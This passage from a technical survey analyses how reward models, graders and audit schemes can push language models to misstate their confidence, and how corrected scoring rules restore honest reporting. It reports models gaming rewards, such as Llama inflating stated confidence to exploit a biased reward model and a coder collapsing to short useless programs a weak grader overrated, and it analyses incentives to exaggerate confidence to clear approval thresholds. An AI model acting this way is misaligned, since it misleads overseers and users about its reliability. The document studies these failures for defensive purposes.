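| Worse reply against better reply, no confidence given | 8% | 25% |

In the first two rows, the replies differ only in the added confidence figure, so only that figure can explain the preference. ArmoRM could usually pick the better reply, but a high confidence on the worse one reversed its choice in most pairs.

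To see how this affects training, Leng and colleagues used reinforcement learning on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In one run, they asked for a confidence in some prompts and used an ordinary reward model to score the responses with the confidence included. They compared this run with two remedies.

In the first remedy, PPO-M, Leng and colleagues trained the reward model further to score better replies higher when they state high confidence and worse replies higher when they state low confidence. Before this training, the Llama reward model gave the higher score to the high-confidence version of 94% of the worse replies, and afterwards it did so for 38%.

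PPO-C leaves the reward model alone but removes the stated confidence before scoring the reply. If r is the resulting score, r̄ a running average of recent scores and q the stated confidence, the final reward is

r + 2(r − r̄)(q − 0.5)

A high confidence therefore raises the reward for replies that score above average and lowers it for the others. These are averages over six question sets, with the models reasoning before they answered:

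| | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | Llama accuracy | Mistral ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.35 | 0.57 | 58.3% | 0.34 |
| No confidence requested in training | 0.30 | 0.58 | 64.4% | 0.34 |
| Ordinary reward model reads the confidence | 0.35 | 0.54 | 63.9% | 0.33 |
| PPO-M | 0.26 | 0.57 | 66.1% | 0.27 |
| PPO-C | 0.21 | 0.58 | 65.8% | 0.30 |

Llama seems to have exploited the reward model's bias. On a set of counting problems, Llama trained with the ordinary reward model was right 66.3% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.337 and an AUROC of 0.5. Stating 100% confidence in every answer would give the same calibration error and AUROC. Mistral's calibration hardly changed when the reward model's input included its stated confidence, so the experiment shows that training can exploit the bias, but not that it always does.

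Both remedies lowered the calibration error with little or no loss of accuracy. But neither raised Llama's average AUROC above its level after training without confidence requests, so most of the improvement came from a better overall level of confidence. PPO-C's formula helps explain this. It is linear in q, so the best report is 100% if the expected score is above average and 0% if it is below. PPO-C prevents the stated confidence from influencing the reward model, but scores that confidence with a rule that isn't proper.

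Later tests suggest that the bias has persisted. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that language reward models rated direct answers higher whether or not they were correct, and often rated a wrong answer above a correct one that expressed uncertainty. The bias varies between models, though. When confidence was stated as low, medium or high, the ratings from two models based on Llama 8B correlated fairly well with correctness before any remedy.

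Examples from *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a test of language models as graders of job interviews, are harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B gave a score of 1 to a candidate who said of feedback, "I try to take it constructively and see it as a chance to grow". The paper suggests that the words "I try to" may have lowered the score, but the model's stated reason was the reply's lack of detail, which is a fair criticism.

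### Hiding the confidence from the grader

If the grader doesn't receive the stated confidence, changing q alone can't change the verdict, so the slope m′(q) is zero and the best report is again m. A developer can remove the confidence from the reply, have the grader judge the rest, and score the confidence with the quadratic rule. This combines the useful part of PPO-C with a proper score.

Hiding the stated confidence from the grader may not be enough, because the answer itself can sound confident. Suppose the model replaces "probably Canberra" with "certainly Canberra", and this raises m, the chance that the grader accepts the answer, from 0.6 to 0.7. Under RLCR, the model's maximum expected reward rises from 0.36 to 0.49, and the stated confidence that maximizes it rises from 60% to 70%, although the answer is no more likely to be right.

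For short factual questions, the developer can reduce this problem by giving the grader only the final answer, without the reasoning or the surrounding sentence. This is harder for a proof or a medical explanation, because the grader needs the full text to judge it. Words such as "probably" may also be part of a correct answer, and removing them could make it false.

### Audits that depend on the report

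Checking answers against the truth takes time and money, so a developer may check only some of them. The developer might reasonably start with the most confident claims, since errors there could do the most harm. If the reward also depends on whether an answer is checked, the model can influence its reward by changing the confidence it reports to make a check more or less likely.

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for a different kind of report. A model answers a question and then states, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each factor, or part of the input, influenced its answer. To audit a factor, the researchers replace it three times and record the share of replacements that change the answer. They then apply a quadratic penalty to the difference between this share and the stated importance. Factors they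 don't audit incur no penalty.

When the chance of an audit is proportional to the stated importance, the model can avoid every penalty by rating all factors zero. An honest model usually can't, because three replacements give only a noisy estimate of a factor's influence. If the true influence is 0.5, the noise alone adds an average penalty of 0.5 × 0.5/3, or about 0.083, per audit. The score is strictly proper, but the proof holds only when the report doesn't affect whether the score counts.

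A bonus for each audited factor with a positive rating creates the opposite problem. If the bonus is B, rating an irrelevant factor at x earns B − x² in an audit. Any rating between 0 and √B therefore earns more than the honest rating of zero, which earns nothing.

When the model reports its confidence in an answer, whether it overstates or understates that confidence also depends on where the score's zero lies. Suppose the answer has a chance p = 0.7 of being correct, the chance of an audit equals the stated confidence, and an unaudited answer earns 0. If an audited answer earns −(q − a)², an honest report earns −0.147 on average, so the model does best to state 0% and avoid the audit. Adding 1 to the audited score gives the bounded reward S. An honest report then earns 0.553 on average, but the best report is 100%, which guarantees an audit and earns 0.70 on average.

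If the chance of an audit doesn't depend on the report, the expected reward is a constant times the usual expected score, so honest reporting maximizes it. Zhang and colleagues also consider a mixed rule, which spreads a share of the audits evenly across all factors and assigns the rest to those with high ratings. They recommend spreading about 10% of the audits evenly, which made honesty better than hiding everything in almost all their examples.

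That share isn't always enough. Suppose every factor has an influence of 0.5. Honest reports lose 0.083 per audit, while reporting zeros loses 0.333 per audit but leaves only the evenly spread audits, so the even share must exceed 25% for honesty to score better. The proof also compares honesty only with hiding everything. Small distortions could still be rewarded, because they reduce the score only by the square of their size but can shift audits away from the noisier factors. In the paper's numerical tests, honesty scored better than the partial distortions tested when the even share was at least 10%.

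They first tested the incentives on a simulated agent that calculated the best report, using influence estimates from five language models on 800 questions:

| Audit rule | Honest reports | Influential factors hidden | Irrelevant factors inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to stated importance | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0% |
| Proportional, with a bonus | 36.5% | 0.4% | 63.1% |
| Independent of the report | 100% | 0% | 0% |

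Each percentage is a share of all factors. The 63.1% that were reported honestly under proportional audits are probably the irrelevant factors, since the bonus led the agent to inflate the same share of factors. If so, the agent was honest only where the true answer was zero.

The evidence from real models is weaker. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.7-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and three other models a list of reports to choose from, each with its expected reward. The models almost always chose to hide influential factors under proportional audits and to report honestly under independent ones. This mainly shows that they can pick the largest number from a list when told to. When the researchers described only the audit rule and left the models to work out the rewards, the models chose the honest report much less often, even when it had the highest expected reward. In repeated games with feedback,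 proportional audits led to more hiding, but the researchers treat this only as evidence of a tendency, and they didn't train any model on these rewards.

### Rewards for clearing an approval threshold

A developer might let a coding assistant change a program on its own only if it states at least 90% confidence. If the assistant also earns more reward for completing tasks without asking for help, it can gain by stating 90% when it is less confident, even if the developer scores every answer against the real outcome.

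Lovén and colleagues prove that adding a smooth reward h(q) to a strictly proper score makes it no longer strictly proper unless h is constant. At the honest report q = p, the slope of the expected score is zero, so the slope of the expected total is h′(p). Honest reporting can maximize the expected total for every p only if h′ is zero everywhere. The correctness reward in RLCR avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the reported confidence.

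Let A(q) be the chance of approval at a stated confidence of q, and let B be the value of approval, measured on the same scale as the quadratic score. The total expected reward has its highest point where

q = p + BA′(q)/2

provided that A is smooth and B is small. Suppose approval becomes steadily more likely between 60% and 80%, rising from never to always. The slope A′ is then 5, and with B = 0.04 the model adds 10 points to its confidence. If it believes 65%, it should state 75%.

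With a sharp threshold at t, the model overstates its confidence whenever the bonus B is greater than (t − p)². If t = 0.9, a bonus of only 0.04 makes the model state 90% when its belief is anywhere between 70% and 90%. A bonus of 0.25 extends that range down to 40%.

The same problem can arise without an explicit threshold. Suppose a developer scores confidence against the real outcome and adds a general quality score from a reward model that reads the whole reply. If that quality score rises steadily by 0.1 as the stated confidence goes from 0% to 100%, the report with the highest expected reward is 5 percentage points above the honest one. Checking outcomes accurately doesn't prevent this, because the bias comes from the quality score.

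A developer who only wants to approve the right tasks can raise the threshold to allow for the exaggeration. If tasks should go ahead when p is at least 70%, and B = 0.04, the threshold should be 90%. Models with beliefs from 70% to 90% will then state 90% and get approval, while those below 70% would lose more score by exaggerating than they would gain from approval. The right tasks are approved, but users can no longer assume that the stated confidence is the model's actual belief. The method also requires the developer to know B, which must be the same for every task. If B is above 0.09, even a threshold of 100% will let through some tasks with less than a 70% chance of success.

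Lovén and colleagues call their main result a trilemma. When the best action on some tasks has a success probability below the threshold, a model can't always choose the most helpful action, state its honest confidence and also act without asking permission. They define calibration as honesty about each individual answer. A model that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% would pass an ordinary calibration test and clear a threshold of 75% every time, even on tasks where its chance of success was 30%.

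Training may not find the exaggerated report when the threshold is sharp. With p = 0.7, t = 0.9 and a bonus just above 0.04, raising the stated confidence from 70% to 80% lowers the expected score by 0.01 and brings no bonus. A model that tries only small changes could therefore stay at 70%. Lovén and colleagues prove that the average training update does raise the report if the report's random variation is symmetric, follows a bell-shaped or similar curve, and sometimes takes the report across the threshold. They also give examples with asymmetric variation where the average update leaves the report unchanged or lowers it.

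The researchers selected replies instead of training a model. Qwen2.5-7B wrote up to 32 replies to each of 100 arithmetic, factual and programming tasks, and a program chose the reply to each task with the highest sum of quadratic score and approval bonus. The researchers varied the number of replies, the size of the bonus and the threshold, and ran each combination five times, for a total of 540 runs.

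With 32 replies and no bonus, selection cut the Brier score from about 0.55 to 0.27. Adding the largest bonus raised it to 0.39. At a threshold of 70%, the effect was clearest on tasks where the model's accuracy was below the threshold. The share of replies with a confidence between 70% and 80% was 18.6% without selection, 19.2% with random selection, and 65.8% when the program used the bonus to select replies. The same five tests led to the same conclusions with Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B.

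These results confirm that the total reward favours exaggerated confidence among replies that models actually write. They don't show that models learn to exaggerate, because the program selected for the bonus directly. The experiment also measured confidence as an average of token probabilities rather than as stated confidence. The researchers had tried using stated confidence, but 93% of the selected replies gave 100% and the rest gave 95%, which left almost no variation to compare.

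Lovén and colleagues propose two solutions. The first is for the developer to decide in advance which tasks the model may handle alone and send the rest to a trusted person or a stronger system. This preserves helpfulness if that person or system is competent, but the model could still gain by exaggerating, so the developer must be able to enforce the rule. The second is to train a separate critic to state the confidence and to reward it only for accuracy. The critic does best by reporting honestly because it gains nothing from approval.

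A critic needs to predict an answer's chance of success as well as the model that wrote it can. On unfamiliar questions, the separate classifier that Damani and colleagues trained was worse than RLCR at telling right answers from wrong ones. The critic's errors matter most near the threshold, where they can change which tasks go ahead. Halving the size of these errors cuts the loss in the critic's quadratic score to a quarter, but only halves the number of unsuitable tasks that get through.

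## Tying the grader back to real outcomes

A learned grader makes honest confidence the best report only if the grader's average score, given what the model knows, equals the answer's chance of being right. Correcting for the grader's known error rates achieves this until the model finds answers on which those rates are different. A developer who can check some answers exactly can also use these checks, called ground-truth audits, to achieve it. This method is more useful the fewer audits it needs.

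### Why a few checks barely move the report

Suppose the developer picks a random share r of the answers and scores them against the real outcome, while the grader's verdict determines the score for the rest. Leaving out the terms that don't contain q, the expected reward is

−(1 − r)(q − m)² − r(q − p)²

Setting its slope to zero gives the best report:

q = (1 − r)m + rp

The persuasive answer from before is right 30% of the time, and the grader accepts it 80% of the time. If the developer audits 5% of answers, the best report is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 77.5%, only 2.5 points lower than without audits. Auditing half the answers lowers it to 55%, and the developer would have to audit 90% to bring it within 5 points of the true 30%.

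### An exact correction

The audits have so little effect because each one counts only once, while it stands for many answers that nobody checked. With 5% audits, each should count 20 times. The developer therefore pays S(q, g) for every answer, and on audited answers adds

[S(q, a) − S(q, g)]/r

An answer is audited with probability r, so this correction adds S(q, a) − S(q, g) on average. The S(q, g) terms cancel, leaving an average reward of S(q, a), and the best report is again q = p.

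For the persuasive answer, suppose the grader accepts every right version, so that 30% are right and accepted, 50% are wrong and accepted, and 20% are wrong and rejected. With r = 0.05, the averages are:

| Stated confidence | From the verdicts | From the audits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.59 | +0.20 | 0.79 |
| 80% | 0.84 | −0.30 | 0.54 |

On the verdicts alone, 80% scores better, but adding the audits reverses the order. The totals equal the rewards S would give if the developer checked every answer.

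Unlike surrogate scoring rules, this correction doesn't require the developer to know the grader's error rates. It also works if the grader favours confident wording, because the verdict cancels out regardless of what influenced it. If the developer corrects the whole RLCR reward this way, the model's best choice is again the plain answer, which is more likely to be right.

The correction requires every report to have the same chance r of an audit. If the developer checks confident answers more often but still divides by the average r, the model can gain by changing its report. Dividing by each answer's actual chance of an audit fixes this. For example, a developer can check 10% of the answers with high stated confidence and 2% of the others, dividing by 0.10 and 0.02 respectively. Every answer must have some chance of an audit.

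Training algorithms that divide rewards by each group's standard deviation largely undo the correction. Suppose the developer audits all the replies to 5% of the questions. The division shrinks the enlarged rewards in these groups to about the size of those in the other groups, so the audits again count for about 5% of the total.

### Large payments and the zero floor

For a yes-or-no verdict, the audit correction is (a − g)(2q − 1)/r, which is zero when the grader was right (a = g) or the stated confidence was 50% (q = 0.5). With r = 0.05, a wrong answer stated with 100% confidence gets 1 − 20 = −19 if the grader accepted it, and a right answer stated with 100% confidence gets 0 + 20 = 20 if the grader rejected it. In general, rewards range from 1 − 1/r to 1/r.

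Setting negative payments to zero would remove the penalties that make honesty best. For the persuasive answer, an audit that reveals a wrong acceptance gives a negative payment whenever the stated confidence is above about 52%. With a zero floor, the expected reward above that point is

0.2 + 1.55q − 0.975q²

This is highest at q = 0.795, where it equals 0.816. The honest report of 30% gets an average of 0.79, so the model does best by stating 79.5%, which is even higher than what it would state if the developer had mixed in the audits without enlarging them. A cap at 1 would make this worse by cutting the honest report's average to about 0.60.

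Adding 19 to every payment and dividing by 39 puts the reward between 0 and 1 and keeps the honest report the best one. But it also reduces the expected loss from misreporting from (q − p)² to about 0.026(q − p)². Any other reward that varies with the stated confidence, such as a bonus for approval, could easily outweigh such a small penalty.

A simpler scheme gives a stronger incentive for honesty within the same limits. The developer gives a reward of S(q, a) on audited answers and a fixed reward on all others, ignoring the grader when scoring confidence. Honest reporting again maximizes the expected reward, and misreporting lowers it by 0.05(q − p)², nearly twice as much as before. The grader is therefore worth keeping in the confidence score only if it reduces the number of audits that training needs.

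### How many audits are enough

Any positive share of random audits makes honesty the best report on average. How many audits it takes for this to show through the noise depends on the grader. Under the correction, the comparison between two labels depends on the outcome only through an adjusted value, which is g for unaudited answers and g + (a − g)/r for audited ones. Its average is p and its variance is

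p(1 − p) + B(1 − r)/r

where B is the grader's average squared error on answers of this kind. For yes-or-no verdicts, B is the share that are wrong. Distinguishing a stated confidence of q from an honest p then takes about

16[p(1 − p) + B(1 − r)/r]/(q − p)²

answers, of which the developer audits a share r. The table compares a label of 80% with an honest 70%, at r = 0.05:

| What scores the unaudited answers | Squared error B | Audits needed |
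|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a fixed amount) | – | 336 |
| Grader with e0 = 0.2 and e1 = 0.1 | 0.130 | 214 |
| Grader with GPT-5.5's error rates on MMMU-Pro | 0.230 | 366 |
| The same grader, with verdicts turned into probabilities | 0.168 | 272 |

With GPT-5.5's error rates, counting the grader's yes-or-no verdicts as 1 and 0 adds more noise than it removes, and the developer would do better to ignore them. For answers that are 70% likely to be right, an acceptance by this grader raises the probability to 83% and a rejection lowers it to 38%. If the developer uses these two figures in place of 1 and 0, it needs fewer audits than it would without the grader.

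When r is small, the number of audits needed is close to 16B/(q − p)² and barely depends on r. A developer therefore needs a roughly fixed number of audits for each kind of answer the model can tell apart, and can spread them over as many answers as training uses. Reducing that number requires a grader with a smaller squared error.

### A judge trained to give calibrated scores

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) tested such a grader during reinforcement learning. The grader, FxAI-DM, is a language model of about 26 billion parameters with an added output layer that gives a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question. It receives a problem and a proposed answer, but not the reference answer, and gives the probability that the proposed answer is correct. The researchers ask the question with the two options in both orders and average the results, which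 removes any preference for the first option.

They then fit two numbers, A and C, that convert this raw probability x into the final score s:

ln[s/(1 − s)] = A ln[x/(1 − x)] + C

The fit gave A = 1.036 and C = −0.556, so a raw 50% becomes 36%. The abstract mentions about a hundred labels, but the judge used in training relied on 1,024 labelled answers, all written by four other models. The researchers then kept A and C fixed.

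Each run trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 mathematics problems for 100 steps, and only the reward differed between runs. One alternative reward came from an ordinary judge built from the same underlying language model. This judge received the same prompt and the same two-number calibration, but its score came from next-token probabilities.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Judge's ECE during training | Judge's Brier score |
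|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | – | – |
| Random | 72.8% | – | – |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | 0.141 | 0.106 |
| FxAI-DM | 76.8% | 0.074 | 0.077 |
| Reference answers | 76.9% | – | – |

FxAI-DM's average score stayed 4 to 6 points below the model's real accuracy throughout the 100 steps, so the model didn't learn to inflate it. If its squared error of 0.077 also held for answers that are 70% likely to be right, ruling out the 80% label in the last example would take about 134 audits instead of 336. The better calibration didn't clearly improve the model's accuracy, since the 1.3-point difference between the two judges is within the margin of error.

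A judge can have a low calibration error overall and still fail the honesty condition. In another run, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the model only on the 1,758 problems that it had solved at most three times in eight attempts. The judge gave answers to these problems an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were. If the judge scored stated confidence, a model that recognized these problems would maximize its reward by overstating its confidence by about 11 percentage points on average. Across the full set of problems, it would do so by understating its confidence by about 5 points, so no single shift in the judge's scores can correct both errors.

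The scores were also too high in some other subjects. Answers that FxAI-DM scored above 90% were right 87% of the time in mathematics but only 74% of the time in programming. Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that a judge that reads code without running it can miss a rare case in which the program fails. Refitting the two numbers on 100 labelled programs lowered the calibration error for programming from 0.142 to 0.090.

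The experiment is only preliminary evidence about confidence training. The reward applied only to answers, so the model stated no confidence that could influence the judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the judge, and they ran each kind of training once, only on mathematics. The judge was also about 15 times the size of the model. A model as capable as its judge would be more likely to detect things that the judge misses.

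### Refitting the grader as the model changes

FxAI-DM stayed fairly well calibrated for 100 steps without any new labels. A much weaker grader failed badly in an experiment by Reddy M and Karmakar (*Proof-Carrying Cognition*, 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for 400 steps to write short Python programs. Their grader was a linear formula that predicted test results from features of the code's text and structure. They fitted it to 1,600 programs they had run. They deliberately chose a weak grader so that any exploitation would show up in a small experiment.

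In one run, they left the formula unchanged. In another, every 25 steps, they ran the tests on 10% of the recent programs and refitted the formula with the results. A third run used the same schedule, but a language model's judgements replaced the test results. In the last run, real tests determined the reward for every program. The table gives averages for the final 25 steps:

| Grader | Score it gave | Score from real tests | Difference |
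|---|---|---|---|
| Never refitted | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.552 |
| Refitted on a language model's judgements | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.241 |
| Refitted on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.131 |
| Real tests for every program | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0 |

With the unchanged formula, the real score rose to 0.617 and then collapsed, as the model settled on useless programs of about 17 tokens that the formula rated highly. Refitting the formula on real results prevented most of the collapse. Refitting it on a language model's judgements helped less, because those judgements differed from the test results by 0.32 on average.

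This evidence is very small in scale, since the table shows one run per grader, all on a single consumer computer. Even at this scale, refitting didn't satisfy the honesty condition. If the refitted formula had scored stated confidence, the highest-scoring reports would have averaged about 53% on programs that earned 40%. Each refit uses programs the model has already written, so it comes too late for whatever the model tries next, and a linear formula can't capture every way a program can fail.

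The audits also gave no reliable warning of overrating. Reddy M and Karmakar had predicted that the formula's error on audited programs would correlate with how much it overrated programs in general. The correlation was 0.06, below the 0.5 they had set as a pass mark.

A developer can use the same audits to refit the grader and to correct the reward. Refitting reduces the squared error B, and the correction removes the remaining bias. The grader must score each answer before that answer's audit result is used for refitting. Otherwise the grader would look more accurate on audited answers than on the rest, and the correction would be too small.

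Recalibrating the grader's average scores is a poor substitute for either. In another experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to score programs without running them, then fitted a curve that converted its scores into average test results. This reduced the typical error by about 30%. But Haiku had scored most programs too low, so the curve raised its scores, including those of programs it already overrated. For the most overrated program among 32 attempts at each problem, the gap between the score and the test result grew from 0.52 to 0.76. Training tends to move a model towards such programs. The original gap of 0.52 came from ordinary attempts at the problems, so this can happen without deliberate deception.

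Auditing the answers that the grader rated highest saved labels in artificial programming tasks but not on real code. In the artificial tasks, 150 audits of the highest-rated programs improved the grader more than 1,500 audits of random programs. On real code, 720 random audits did at least as well as 720 targeted ones. A developer who wants to concentrate audits on highly rated answers can still use the exact correction, provided that every other answer has a known chance of being audited.

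### Calibrating many judges with few labels

Another way to reduce B is to combine several graders. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) examined whether a developer with limited labels should keep only the most accurate judges or calibrate all of them together. Each judge picked the better of two replies. Li weighted each vote by ln[c/(1 − c)], where c is the judge's estimated accuracy, and added the weighted votes. A three-parameter curve, fitted to labelled comparisons, then converted the total into a probability.

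A judge that is right only 30% of the time gets a negative weight and is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time. Li also proves that adding a judge can never worsen the lowest Brier score achievable from the votes, if the developer knows how to interpret them. This matters for the honesty condition because a grader that uses more information leaves fewer errors for the model to predict. It is harder to estimate how to interpret the votes from a small sample, so experiments are needed to show whether a larger panel helps in practice.

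On RewardBench, the full panel of 104 judges reached an average logarithmic loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the five most accurate judges needed more than 300. But losses this low are hard to reconcile with the judges' accuracy. On another benchmark, JudgeBench, a simple majority vote was right 70% of the time, yet its loss after calibration was only 0.023. When the reply rated less likely to be better turns out to be better, the loss on that comparison is at least ln 2, or 0.69, so an average loss of 0.023 allows this in at most 3.3% of comparisons. Calibration would therefore have had to raise accuracy from 70% to almost 97%. One possible explanation is that nearly all the comparisons had the same label, which the calibration curve could predict without using the judges' votes. The 75-label figure is therefore weak evidence about how many labels a developer needs.

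The tests also used fixed sets of replies, so they can't show whether 75 labels would still be enough after a model had trained against the panel, or whether errors shared by many judges would become easier to exploit.

### Truthful reports from people who want high grades

Audits can work without a grader. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) consider students who take an exam at home and report their own scores. Grades should be close to the students' real competence, but every student wants a high grade, and the teacher can call in only some of them for a supervised test.

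If the supervised test reveals competence exactly, the best scheme has a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.6 and no grade can be negative. Anyone who reports 0.6 or less gets 0.6 without a test. A student who reports a higher value t is tested with probability (t − 0.6)/t and gets zero if caught lying. A student who falsely reports 0.9 has a one-in-three chance of being tested, so the lie earns (2/3) × 0.9 = 0.6 on average, no more than an honest report would. Meir and colleagues prove that no scheme meeting their conditions can both test fewer students and give more accurate grades.

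This fails when the test is noisy, because an honest student can also do worse than reported. A single answer is an extreme case, since a model that honestly states 70% confidence still gets an outcome of either 0 or 1, and neither proves that it lied. Meir and colleagues show that applying a quadratic score to the audited reports and accepting the others at face value doesn't help. Suppose each answer is audited with probability r, and a report of q earns 2qa − q² if the audit finds outcome a, and q if there is no audit. A model whose true confidence is p then maximizes its expected reward by reporting p + (1 − r)/(2r), up to 100%. Even if half the answers are audited, that means adding 50 percentage points to its true confidence, up to the same limit.

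Their solution makes the expected payment quadratic while the individual payments are not. The chance of an audit equals the stated confidence q, an unaudited answer earns q + 1/4, and an audited one earns 2a − 3/4. The average is

q(2p − 3/4) + (1 − q)(q + 1/4) = 1/4 + 2pq − q²

This is the expected RLCR reward plus a quarter, so honesty is best even though the stated confidence affects the chance of an audit. The model's reward ranges only from −0.75 to 1.25. But a model whose stated confidence averages 60% needs audits on 60% of its answers, and auditing fewer requires very large penalties. In Meir and colleagues' general version, cutting the chance of an audit to a tenth of the stated confidence makes the reward for an audited wrong answer −99.75.

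They conjecture that, with noisy checks and no negative grades, no scheme does better than a mixture of testing everyone and giving everyone the top grade. This limit matters less in training, where a developer can add the same constant to every reward. Their scheme also doesn't use a grader, so it can't reduce the number of audits as a good grader does, but a bad grader can't undermine it either.

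### Where no outcome can be checked

Some answers will never be audited because checking whether they are right is impossible or impractical. Examples include a judgement about what would have happened under a different policy, or a claim that one essay is better argued than another. No reward formula that relies on the grader's verdict alone can elicit honest confidence in such answers. Suppose a model expects the grader to accept each of two answers 80% of the time, but believes that one is 80% likely to be right and the other 30%. Any given report has the same expected reward for both answers, so if 80% is the only best report for the first, it is also the only best report for the second.

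The developer must therefore assume something about how the verdicts relate to the truth. Surrogate scoring rules can work if separate graders make independent errors. Another option is to audit the grader on questions whose answers can be checked and assume that its errors are similar on the rest. FxAI-DM's scores on hard problems and on code show how that assumption can fail, and no audit would reveal the failure on questions that nobody can check.

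Some questions, such as forecasts, cannot be checked now but can be checked later. For a broader claim, a developer can ask the model for predictions that follow from it and score them once the outcomes are known. Honest confidence in the predictions still gives little information about the parts of the claim that have no observable consequences. For those parts, the model can learn to state how likely the grader is to accept the answer, and a developer who shows users that figure should tell them what it measures.
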